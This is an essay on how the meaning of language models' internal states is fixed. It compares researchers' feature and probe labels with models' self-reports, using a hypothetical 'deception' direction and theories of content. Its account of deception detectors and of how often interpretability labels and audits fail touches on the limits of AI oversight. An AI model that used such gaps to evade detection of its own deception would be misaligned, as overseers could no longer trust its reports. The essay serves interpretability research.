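# What fixes the meaning of a model's internal states: interpretability labels compared with the model's own reports

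## What it means for an internal state to have content

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining the numbers they compute along the way. Much of this work involves describing what a part of a network is about, such as French or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually arrive at these descriptions by finding the inputs that make the part respond. With language models, the networks behind chatbots, they can also ask the model what is going on inside it, or train it to answer. The two methods sometimes give different answers. Deciding between them requires experiments, but also some view about how a state inside a machine can be about anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the general question of how physical or computational states come to have content as one of the central problems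 of the philosophy of mind.

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a language model reads or writes a passage in which one person misleads another, and they label the pattern "deception". While the pattern is strong, they ask the model to describe its own state, and it answers that it is being polite. What would make either description right?

The case is hypothetical, but features with labels like this exist. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that GemmaScope, a public collection of features that researchers extracted from Google's Gemma models, includes some automatically labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Researchers also differ on whether polite falsehoods count as deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception detectors for language models, includes the white lie among its sixteen core types of deception.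 *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, counts only statements that materially mislead the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome, and under its coding rules politeness does not establish equivocation. A model that thanks a user warmly for a useless suggestion has told a white lie, but probably has not deceived anyone by *AgentDecept*'s standard. If the pattern occurs mainly in cases like that one, the researchers and the model may both be partly right.

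### Activations, features, probes and reports

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer of the network then revises that list using other tokens in the text (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The list at one layer and one position is called an activation.

On a popular simplifying assumption, an activation is a sum. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets it out as follows. If a state captures the concepts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, and each concept cᵢ has its own vector e(cᵢ), then the activation a is

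a = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)

Each concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A researcher who knows a direction v can measure how strongly it is present in an activation a by computing the dot product v·a. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the network kept mentioning the bridge.

A feature is a direction, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers treat as carrying one content. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property they chose in advance from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An external label is a description that researchers or their tools attach to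 a feature or a probe. A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, reasons or goals.

None of this guarantees that a given state has content. *Use and usability* (2026) compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. It uses "internal state" for anything researchers measure inside a system, from brain-scan readings to the activations of a network's hidden units, whether or not it represents something. This neutral definition is worth keeping because the disputed pattern might be about deception, politeness, some mixture that English has no word for, or nothing in particular.

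### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a content from its vehicle, the thing that carries it. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is what they are about. The six printed letters of "polite" are also a vehicle, and they represent politeness without being polite. In a neural network, the vehicle might be the activity of a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content might be dogs, the past tense or rudeness.

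Interpretability researchers tend to use "feature" both for a component of the model and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment, a practice Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. An earlier post by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network, but the same paper describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, but they also called features directions in activation space. Researchers who use "feature" for something inside the model also differ on what that thing is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability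 Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the objects called features. It is safest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, the component inside the model.

The ambiguity causes some confusion in the deception case because "we found the deception feature" combines two claims, that a direction works as a unit inside the model and that this direction is about deception. Researchers may have excellent evidence that the direction exists, recurs across contexts and changes the output when they amplify it. That evidence does little to show that the direction is about deception, since a direction about politeness would also recur and change the output. Similarly, the model's report is evidence about the direction's content only if it concerns that direction. A model that answers "politeness" might be describing some other part of the same activation,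 or just its own last sentence.

A state's content is also different from what the system does with it. Williams and colleagues contrast believing that the house is on fire with intending to make that true, which are very different attitudes to the same proposition. Similarly, a model that summarises a novel about a swindler presumably needs some state about deception, even though it isn't deceiving anyone. Williams and colleagues cite the standard definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief, and philosophers still dispute whether language models have intentions. So the label "deception" could be right about the content of a direction in the model, while the model's report that it isn't deceiving anyone is right about its conduct. The same might well be true when a model politely refuses to help with a fraud. The label and the report conflict only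 when both are claims about what the state represents.

### Externalism and internalism

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the system, such as its environment, its history or its linguistic community. The best-known argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but a compound he called XYZ, which tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam held that the word "water" applied to H₂O when used by Oscar, an English speaker on Earth at that date, and to XYZ when used by his duplicate on Twin Earth, who matched him in every thought and feeling. If so, what is inside a speaker does not settle what his words apply to.

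The example has a flaw, since a human body is mostly water and the two men could not be duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He said that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, but his word "elm" still applied to elms, just as it did when used by people who could tell the trees apart. Tyler Burge later extended this social side of the argument from words to thoughts, with a case about arthritis.

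Externalism is a view about what determines a state's content, and it leaves open where the state is located. Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" is therefore slightly misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with an analogy from Donald Davidson. Sunburn is on the skin, but it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Similarly, an activation can be entirely on a chip while its content depends on something elsewhere.

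In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers says that if externalism is correct, interpreting an AI system probably requires knowledge of its environment as well as its computations. The deception case can be turned into a Twin Earth case. Imagine two communities that produce exactly the same texts. In one, "I would be delighted" is a polite convention that nobody takes literally, while in the other, people use it to successfully deceive each other. This is far-fetched, but no more so than the original Twin Earth case. The same training procedure could produce the same network from either set of texts, with the same directions and the same activating inputs. An externalist could hold that one direction is about politeness in the first network and about deception in the second, and that examining the networks alone would not reveal the difference.

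Internalists hold that content depends only on what is inside the system. Philosophers call this narrow content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains it with a penny. The penny's shape depends only on the penny, but whether it is in somebody's pocket depends on where it is. Narrow content would be like the shape, so any exact duplicate of the system would share it.

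Ned Block proposed that a state's role in reasoning and decision, roughly what leads to it and what it leads to, could fix its content from inside the system. A logical symbol illustrates the idea. Suppose that a thinker who believes P and believes Q tends to believe P\*Q, and that a thinker who believes P\*Q tends to believe P and to believe Q. It is hard to see what "\*" could mean except "and", and we can tell this without looking at the environment. To apply the method to the disputed direction, we would trace how it interacts with the rest of the network. The evidence would favour deception if the direction works together with states that track what the reader knows and helps to keep a material fact out of the answer, and politeness if it mostly softens refusals and adds thanks.

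Explaining content by role works better for "and" than for "elm". If every connection counts towards a state's role, a small change anywhere in the system changes contents nearly everywhere, so hardly any content in a network still in training would survive an update. Role also does not seem to determine when a thought is true, and Block himself asked whether narrow content is really content. Externalists have difficult cases too, such as Gabriel Segal's examples of the concepts witch and phlogiston. Neither witches nor phlogiston exist, yet people have reasoned with these concepts and acted on the results, so whatever explains that reasoning does not seem to come from the thing the concept is about.

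Some philosophers, including Chalmers, accept both sorts of content. Chalmers suggests that the narrow sort may be enough for many interpretability purposes. This seems right for prediction, because two identical networks given the same input will compute the same thing, whatever their words refer to. It is less clear for checking honesty, because whether a statement is false depends on what its words refer to.

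### What makes it so, and how anyone can tell

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what "550" means, and the bank says it represents how creditworthy she is. When she asks what makes it mean that, the bank shows her a diagram of the network and explains that the same program, trained on different data, could have rated political affiliation or favourite films. She then points to one neuron's output, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank insists that it means nothing by itself.

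What makes "550" a credit score is a constitutive question, a question about what gives a state its content. Externalism and internalism are rival answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines externalism as the view that contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on items in the external world. The evidential question is what would be good reason to believe that a state has a certain content. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction between theories of what grounds content and methods for ascribing it.

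Sunburn shows how much the evidence for what something is can differ from what makes it that thing. A doctor recognises a sunburn from the look of the skin, and the patient remembers falling asleep on the beach. Both are good evidence, and either could be mistaken, but the burn is a sunburn because the sun caused it, not because of the diagnosis or the memory. An external label is in something like the doctor's position, and a self-report is in something like the patient's.

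The comparison with patients gives a model's self-report slightly too much credit. Patients can undoubtedly remember an afternoon, but it is an open question whether models have privileged access to their own states, meaning a way of knowing them that an observer with only the inputs and outputs lacks. Williams and colleagues note that early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured only whether the reports were accurate. A model can produce an accurate report without privileged access, by inferring it from what it has learned about systems like itself.

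External labels face a problem that more data of the same kind will not solve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) asks what a given interpretability finding establishes about a mechanism and what it leaves unresolved. Suppose a probe can read deception from the model's activations, and the output changes as expected when researchers remove that information. Millière and Buckner argue that such tests do not by themselves establish content, because a state with content must be capable of being wrong and the tests do not supply a standard of error. Suppose the direction the probe reads also responds strongly to a sincere compliment. Either the direction represents deception and responded in error, or it represented politeness all along, and the record of activating inputs is the same in both cases.

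A theory of content supplies the standard for judging whether a label or a report is correct, and the choice of theory affects how much each is worth. If a state's usual causes fix what it is about, a list of the inputs that activate it is a sample of those causes. On a role-based view, the list covers only some of the relevant facts, because the state's effects also count, possibly including its effect on what the model says when asked. If training history helps fix content, an investigator would need to consult records that appear in neither the label nor the report.

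## How researchers label features and probes

To write an external label by hand, researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. Studies that do this typically cover about a hundred features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how automated labels go wrong, reports that a sparse autoencoder usually produces between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Language models therefore write most labels and usually grade them too.

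### Finding the features

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a language model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the following version. Given an activation a, the autoencoder first computes a list of coefficients

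c = ReLU(Ma + b)

where M is a matrix of learned numbers, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of M is one direction fᵢ in the dictionary. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of these directions:

â = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ

Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L(a) = ‖a − â‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₖ|)

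The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalises the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and the researcher chooses the penalty's weight, α. Cunningham and colleagues also held every direction at the same length, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. A feature's activation at a given token is its coefficient cᵢ.

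This loss has no term for meaning. A direction is in the dictionary because it helps to reconstruct activations using only a few active directions, and it may or may not correspond to something English has a word for. Researchers label the directions after training.

### Writing and scoring a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automated procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to single neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, and others soon applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version of the procedure.

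Researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record how active the feature is at every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They pick out the twenty fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, along with the numbers. GPT-4 proposes an explanation of when the feature is active, which becomes the label. A second language model, the simulator, then receives the label and ten other fragments, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. It has to predict the feature's activation at every token from the label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true activations t:

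r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where p̄ and t̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the truth, and a score near 0 means that the label was no help.

Many labels predict a feature's activations poorly. Cunningham and colleagues list labels and scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, slightly worse than a label with no predictive value. Their features still scored higher on average than single neurons, although the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly gone by the last.

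OpenAI's summary of the original work reports that the vast majority of neuron labels scored poorly, and that only a little over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons received a label scoring at least 0.8. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a university group's guide to the method, gives an average of 0.147 for neurons in one layer. Bills and colleagues also tried alternating between writing a description of a direction and shifting the direction to raise its score, which brought the average in the same layer up to 0.718. The improvement is large, but this method searches for directions that are easy to describe, and they may have no particular role in the network's computation.

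### The sample behind the label

A high score means that a label predicts a feature's activations on the fragments chosen for the test. Suppose the activations on the six tokens "the", "Paris", "Lima", "of", "Oslo" and "and" are 0, 5, 5, 0, 5 and 0. The labels "city names" and "capitalised words" both predict these perfectly. If the test also includes "Monday", where the activation is 0, and lower-case "tokyo", where it is 5, only "city names" still predicts every activation.

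| Token | True activation | Predicted from "city names" | Predicted from "capitalised words" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lima | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| tokyo | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Every column has an average of 2.5, and every entry is 2.5 above or below it. For "capitalised words", the six correct predictions each add 6.25 to the numerator and the two wrong ones each subtract 6.25, which gives 25. The denominator is 50, so the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. The correlation for "city names" is still 1.

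The feature was the same in both calculations. The first sample gave no reason to prefer one label to the other, and the second shows only which of these two labels fits better. All four cities in the table are national capitals, so "capital cities" also has a perfect score, and it will keep that score until someone tests a city that isn't a national capital, such as Chicago.

The standard procedure tends to leave out the tokens that would separate rival labels, because it picks passages where the feature is strongly active. The research organisation EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the simulator will do well with it if nearly every "stop" in the scoring sample follows "don't" or "won't". Bills and colleagues also found a "don't stop" neuron, and one of them, Leo Gao, first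 noticed in connection with it that the labels were overly broad.

Labels can also depend on how strong an activation has to be before a passage counts. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the single dimension of the model's activations that best tracked apostrophes, and found that it carried different information at different levels of activation. A label based only on the strongest examples would describe the top of that range and miss the rest. Kim and colleagues therefore drew five examples from each quarter of the activation range. This helps, but all the examples still come from one body of text. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they were "simply describing a correlation". (Whether a correlation could be what gives a state its content is a separate, constitutive question.)

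### Where a probe gets its label

Researchers choose a probe's label before they train it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. Researchers collect prompts, mark each one 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied, and save the model's activation a for each prompt. They then train the probe to predict the marks from the activations. In the simplest design, the probe computes w·a + b and predicts refusal when the result is above zero. Training adjusts w and b to classify as many examples correctly as possible. People will call w the refusal direction because the marks recorded refusal.

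Joshi and colleagues argue that an accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Earlier layers might encode another concept, perhaps the danger of a request, that influences both the activations and the decision to refuse. They make a related point about sentiment and topic. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays and every gloomy one is about illness, nobody can tell from those texts whether a direction tracks sentiment or topic.

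A deception probe has this problem too, and its dataset also depends on how deception is defined. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and *AgentDecept* treat white lies differently, so two researchers who each followed one paper could train probes on the same network, get different directions, and both call the result a deception probe. If the probes classified a polite answer differently, the cause might be the definitions rather than the network.

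One advantage of probes over automated labels is that the trainer builds the dataset and can deliberately include difficult cases, such as sincere compliments and rude lies. The probe then has to distinguish deception from politeness, at least in the kinds of cases the trainer thought of.

### How often labels fail

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the public labels from OpenAI's project. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that mention a certain concept. They tested the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4 itself had rated as well explained. Even for these neurons, the labels had a precision of 0.64, so when a label implied that the neuron would be active, it was wrong more than a third of the time.

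Some high scores do not depend on what the model has learned. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that automated interpretability scores were similar for autoencoders trained on real language models and on models whose weights were still random. Presumably this is because a random network still passes along some information about which word it received, so some directions will respond to particular words. The label "the word 'stop'" might be accurate for such a direction, but we would learn nothing from it about the effects of training.

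McCann argues that labels are too coarse. He reanalysed 722 labelled features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and found only 235 different descriptions. Most features (82.1%) shared their description with at least one other. The description "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features spread over 18 layers. On average, someone trying to identify a feature from its description would be about as uncertain as if they were choosing among seven equally likely features.

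Human experts wrote the descriptions, so the study does not measure automated labels, though McCann expects those to be worse. His counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747 rather than 722, and the one duplicate he mentions does not explain the difference. This discrepancy hardly affects the overall pattern, but it makes the decimal places in the figures less reliable.

It is less clear how much this repetition matters for content. Two printed copies of the word "polite" are different vehicles with the same content, so one dictionary entry covers both. Likewise, 101 features might all be about plural nouns, at different stages of processing. McCann acknowledges that some of the repetition could be harmless in this way, but the experts' notes suggest that much of it isn't. They describe one "plural nouns" feature as active in algebra, another in scientific contexts and another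 mainly in the objects of prepositions. The shared description was true of these features but left out what was distinctive about each.

McCann proposes two remedies. One is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share the label, which would cut the scores for "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. This seems too crude, because it would lower the score of a label that correctly describes two features. The other, discrimination scoring, is better. For each feature, researchers find other features that are active on similar texts. They then collect pairs of texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only one of the others, and ask a language model which text fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, which is chance.

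Kim and colleagues tried to sort failures by their source. They took the 16,384 features of one layer of Gemma-2-9B, with labels from three different language models, and asked three interpretability researchers to put each feature into one of five categories. One category was for features with good explanations. The other four were for failures:

- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept between them along an arbitrary line.
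- Noisy activation: the inputs that activate the feature have no discernible pattern.
- Missed syntax: there is a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, that the labels leave out.
- Missed context: there is a shared topic, field or tone that the labels leave out.

The first two faults are in the autoencoder, and the last two are in the labelling. One of the researchers found a feature that seemed to be active on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state". A second feature was active on "state". Its label was accurate, and the researcher noticed the problem only when comparing the two features.

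The three researchers judged between 45% and 51% of the features to be well explained. They attributed most of the rest to noisy activation, which better labelling would not fix because there is no pattern to describe. The automated scores were bad at identifying these noisy features. When Kim and colleagues assigned categories from the scores alone, they classified 58% of the noisy features in their reference set as well explained.

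These percentages are rough. Each researcher put only 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the other 16,000 or so. On a measure from 0 to 1 that counts all five categories equally, each researcher's results got between 0.37 and 0.41, barely better than the 0.36 from using scores alone. The hand-made judgements got 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's got 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set was not an independent standard either, because one of the paper's authors made it with help from a language model. Still, all three researchers found that about half the features lacked a good label. Such failures could spread, because researchers also use labels of this kind to train verbalizers.

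### Labels from weights and outputs

A list of the inputs that activate a feature does not show what the feature does once it is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could prepare the network to capitalise the next word, or it could count sentences, and the same inputs would activate it either way.

Some researchers therefore look at how a feature affects the model's output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to make the model less likely to produce "s" as the next token, as in "let's". A label based on the feature's inputs would be "apostrophes", while one based on its outputs would be something like "an 's' comes next". These labels are compatible, since an apostrophe is a good reason to expect an "s", but input and output labels won't necessarily be compatible for every feature.

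Researchers can also label a feature without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use only the learned weights. A language model has an embedding, a table that gives each token its initial vector, and an unembedding, a table that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. In the autoencoders they study, each feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that the autoencoder adds to the activation when it is. Liu and Deng compare the first direction with the embedding to see which input tokens tend to activate the feature, and the second with the unembedding to see which output tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top output tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest", which makes the feature easy to label.

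Another feature in the same layer favours "trusted" and "Trust" but also "distrust" and "mistrust". It could represent the topic of trust or just words containing those letters, and the list of tokens isn't enough to tell which. If the feature appeared in an audit under the label "trust", somebody might well take it as a sign that the model trusted the user.

Only about a quarter of the Gemma features had a coherent cluster of output tokens on Liu and Deng's tests. That fraction depends on the thresholds they chose, but the pattern across layers persisted when they changed the thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had a coherent cluster of output tokens, though many had one of input tokens. By the last layer, more than half had a coherent output cluster. A label based on output tokens would therefore miss most of what the early features do. Other features mainly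 affect which earlier words the network attends to, and these may not correspond to any token.

When the method gives a label, the label has some predictive value. Liu and Deng switched off labeled features one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, the change was larger than when they switched off a feature of similar size without a coherent cluster.

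### Checking a label by intervention

Huang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's labels by intervention, treating each label as a claim that the neuron helps cause what the model does with the labelled concept. They found that even the most confident labels had "little to no causal efficacy". A neuron can be active whenever a concept comes up even if the rest of the network doesn't use that activity.

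Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known success, which comes from research on Claude. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Features labelled as representing Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that push the model towards saying "Austin". The Dallas features also affect the Austin ones more directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

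This is much better evidence for the label "Texas" than a list of passages about Texas would be, because the label led to a specific, correct prediction about an input the model had never been given. If the features had merely accompanied talk of Texas, replacing them should have done nothing. If they had been about something vaguer, such as the American South, it is hard to see why replacing them with the California features produced California's capital in particular.

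A positive result covers only the conditions that researchers tested. Joshi and colleagues say that when changing an activation changes refusal, the experiment shows that effect only for the prompts it used. It does not show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the right name. Some features were active for particular names, and switching them off weakened the model's preference for the right one. When he changed the wording or used unfamiliar names, the features' effects on the answer weakened considerably, even in cases where they were active on the same occasions as before. In those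 cases, someone checking only the activations would have concluded that the labels still held.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. Munigety switched off fifteen of the name features at once, and the model still got 98% of the test prompts right. The features may still have had something to do with names, because the network may have had the same information elsewhere, much as Claude has a second internal route from "Dallas" to "Austin". He also found that the features most selective for a name tended to have less effect on the answer, with a correlation of −0.56. That result comes from a handful of features in one small model, so it is weak evidence about networks in general, but it counts against picking features by how consistent their activating inputs are.

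Even a completely successful intervention doesn't fully settle what a feature is about. The California experiment would have had the same result if the Texas features were about the state, the word "Texas", or whatever place has Austin as its capital. Further experiments could narrow this down, for instance by making the same replacement while the model answers questions about borders or governors. But no number of experiments could rule out every alternative, because a network trained on Twin Earth, where the same texts are about a different place called Texas, would give the same answers, including "Sacramento".

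## Theories of content that could make a label correct

Experiments alone cannot fully settle what a feature is about, so a researcher who claims that one label is correct also needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Philosophers have proposed several such theories, and they can imply different labels for the same feature.

As an example, suppose the disputed "deception" direction is active on sincere, gushing compliments as well as on lies. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers says that many theories of content rely on information, use or both. Information concerns what a state correlates with, and use concerns how it affects later processing and behaviour.

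### Information and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske set out an informational theory in 1981. Roughly, a state carries the information that a cow is nearby only if, in the relevant conditions, the state never occurs without a cow nearby. Information in this sense cannot be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if states represented only the information they carry, they could therefore never misrepresent anything.

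A theory that requires only a looser correlation still has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose an animal has a state that is active when it sees a cow, and also when it sees a horse on a dark night. The state correlates better with being a cow or a horse on a dark night than with being a cow. If the best correlation fixes the content, the state means "cow or dark-night horse" and the animal has made no mistake. Yet it seems natural to say that the state is about cows and that the animal sometimes mistakes a horse for one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

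A small calculation shows the same problem for the deception direction. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a standard measure of correlation called mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise left for someone who already knows Y. Suppose researchers test the direction on eight passages. Three contain a lie, one contains a gushing compliment and four contain neither. The direction is active only on the four passages with a lie or a compliment. Let X be whether the direction is active. It is active half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. If Y is whether the passage contains a lie, uncertainty remains only for the five passages without one, and the direction is active on one of those. H(X|Y) is therefore ⅝ × 0.72, or about 0.45 bits, and the mutual information, H(X)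 − H(X|Y), is about 0.55 bits. If Y is whether the passage contains a lie or a gushing compliment, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

Yetman requires a state to carry only some information about what it represents, and to meet other conditions as well. A theory that instead chose the content with the most mutual information would select "lie or gushing compliment" over "deception". Testing more passages would not help, because the description can always be extended to include whatever else activates the direction.

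Dretske's answer was that a state acquires its content during a learning period and can be in error only afterwards. The usual objection is that a horse on a dark night would also have activated the state during the learning period if the learner had met one. The idea looks more promising for neural networks, because their training has a definite end and leaves records. However, nobody marks the lies in the text that a language model first learns from. That text surely also contains some gushing compliments, so the direction probably responded to both lies and compliments from the start.

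### What evolution or training selected

Theories of function are meant to supply the missing standard of error. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped it. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content similarly depends on the history of the mechanisms that use it. Very roughly, a state is about cows if those mechanisms did their job in the past because cows were there. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a man who sees a snake. His experience could be about a snake or about a thin shape with patches of black, red and yellow. An externalist can say it is about a snake because the man's species evolved among dangerous snakes.

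Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, allows learning as well as evolution to establish a system's functions. According to the summary in Harding (2023), *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about it that helps explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

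Applied to the disputed direction, Shea's theory suggests an experiment. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and after a lie, a story is more likely to continue with an exposure or a quarrel. Researchers could switch the direction off and record which predictions get worse. If they get worse after lies but not after compliments, the direction probably survived training because it responded to lies. "Deception" would then be the right label, and the response to compliments would be an error. The usual scoring method would mark this label down for failing to predict the activations on compliments, although on Shea's theory the fault is the model's. (The experiment examines the finished network, so it is only indirect evidence about what happened during training.)

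But functions are often indeterminate. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in their habitat are mostly flies. Evolution would have favoured the same frogs whether the state that triggers the snap is about flies, food or small dark moving things. Likewise, training would have kept the same direction whether it is about lies or about phrases that often come before a quarrel.

Language models complicate this, as Harding mentions, because they go through pre-training and then tuning, which have different objectives. Pre-training might have shaped the direction to track deceitful characters in fiction, and tuning might have kept it because it made the assistant more tactful. In that case, the label "deception" and the model's report of politeness might each fit a different stage of training.

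Theories of function also imply that two otherwise identical networks can differ in content because their histories differ. Suppose that a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers, but without a history of training its states would have no function and therefore no content. This is a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man that forms by chance. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, lists Swampman among philosophers' examples of "semantic zombies", which behave as if their states had content when they have none. Such a network will never occur in practice, but many people find it hard to believe that its "Texas" features would be about nothing.

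Yetman has a different objection to Shea, who ties representation to success. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. This shows that a representation can keep its content when someone misuses it. It is less clear that a representation could acquire content without anyone ever using it successfully, and a theory of function could require success only for acquiring content.

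### Structural correspondence

The theories so far apply to one state at a time. On a structural theory, content depends on the relations among many states, as it does with a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines a structural correspondence as a pairing of internal states with external things in which relations among the states preserve relations among the things. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and the rat may use this pattern to plan a route.

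Language models have similar patterns. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three models prompts that mentioned colours and compared the resulting activations with a standard chart of how similar colours look. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models along which historical events lie roughly in date order.

On a structural theory, the content of the disputed direction would depend on how it relates to the model's other directions. Suppose the model also has directions for fraud, flattery, apology and thanks, and the distances between them reflect how similar these things are. If the disputed direction is close to fraud and far from thanks, that would favour the label "deception".

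But structural correspondences are very easy to find. Williams notes that a match could be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For instance, if writers use the words for similar colours in similar sentences, a model that tracked only which words occur together would end up with something like a colour chart. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task.

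A model that deals only in text seems unable to meet this condition for anything except text. Bender and Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in two castaways' messages and starts replying to one of them. They argued that it would never understand "coconut", because it cannot connect the word with coconuts. Some researchers have replied by appealing to structural correspondence, since the octopus might reproduce the structure of island life without visiting the island. Williams thinks this reply could work only if the octopus's success depends on matching the island as well as the messages. If it doesn't, the best label for our direction might be something like "the kind of thing people write when describing deception".

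### Functional role

Role theories concern what a state does, including its effects on other states. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) that relied almost entirely on these effects. They edited a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit changed something like a belief and not just a stock phrase.

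However, the edit did not work in reverse. When the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could answer in both directions, so the state seems to have only part of the role of that belief. Role theorists don't agree on how much of the role is enough. The same problem would arise if our direction helped the model predict quarrels after lies but had no effect when the model was asked to explain why a character was angry.

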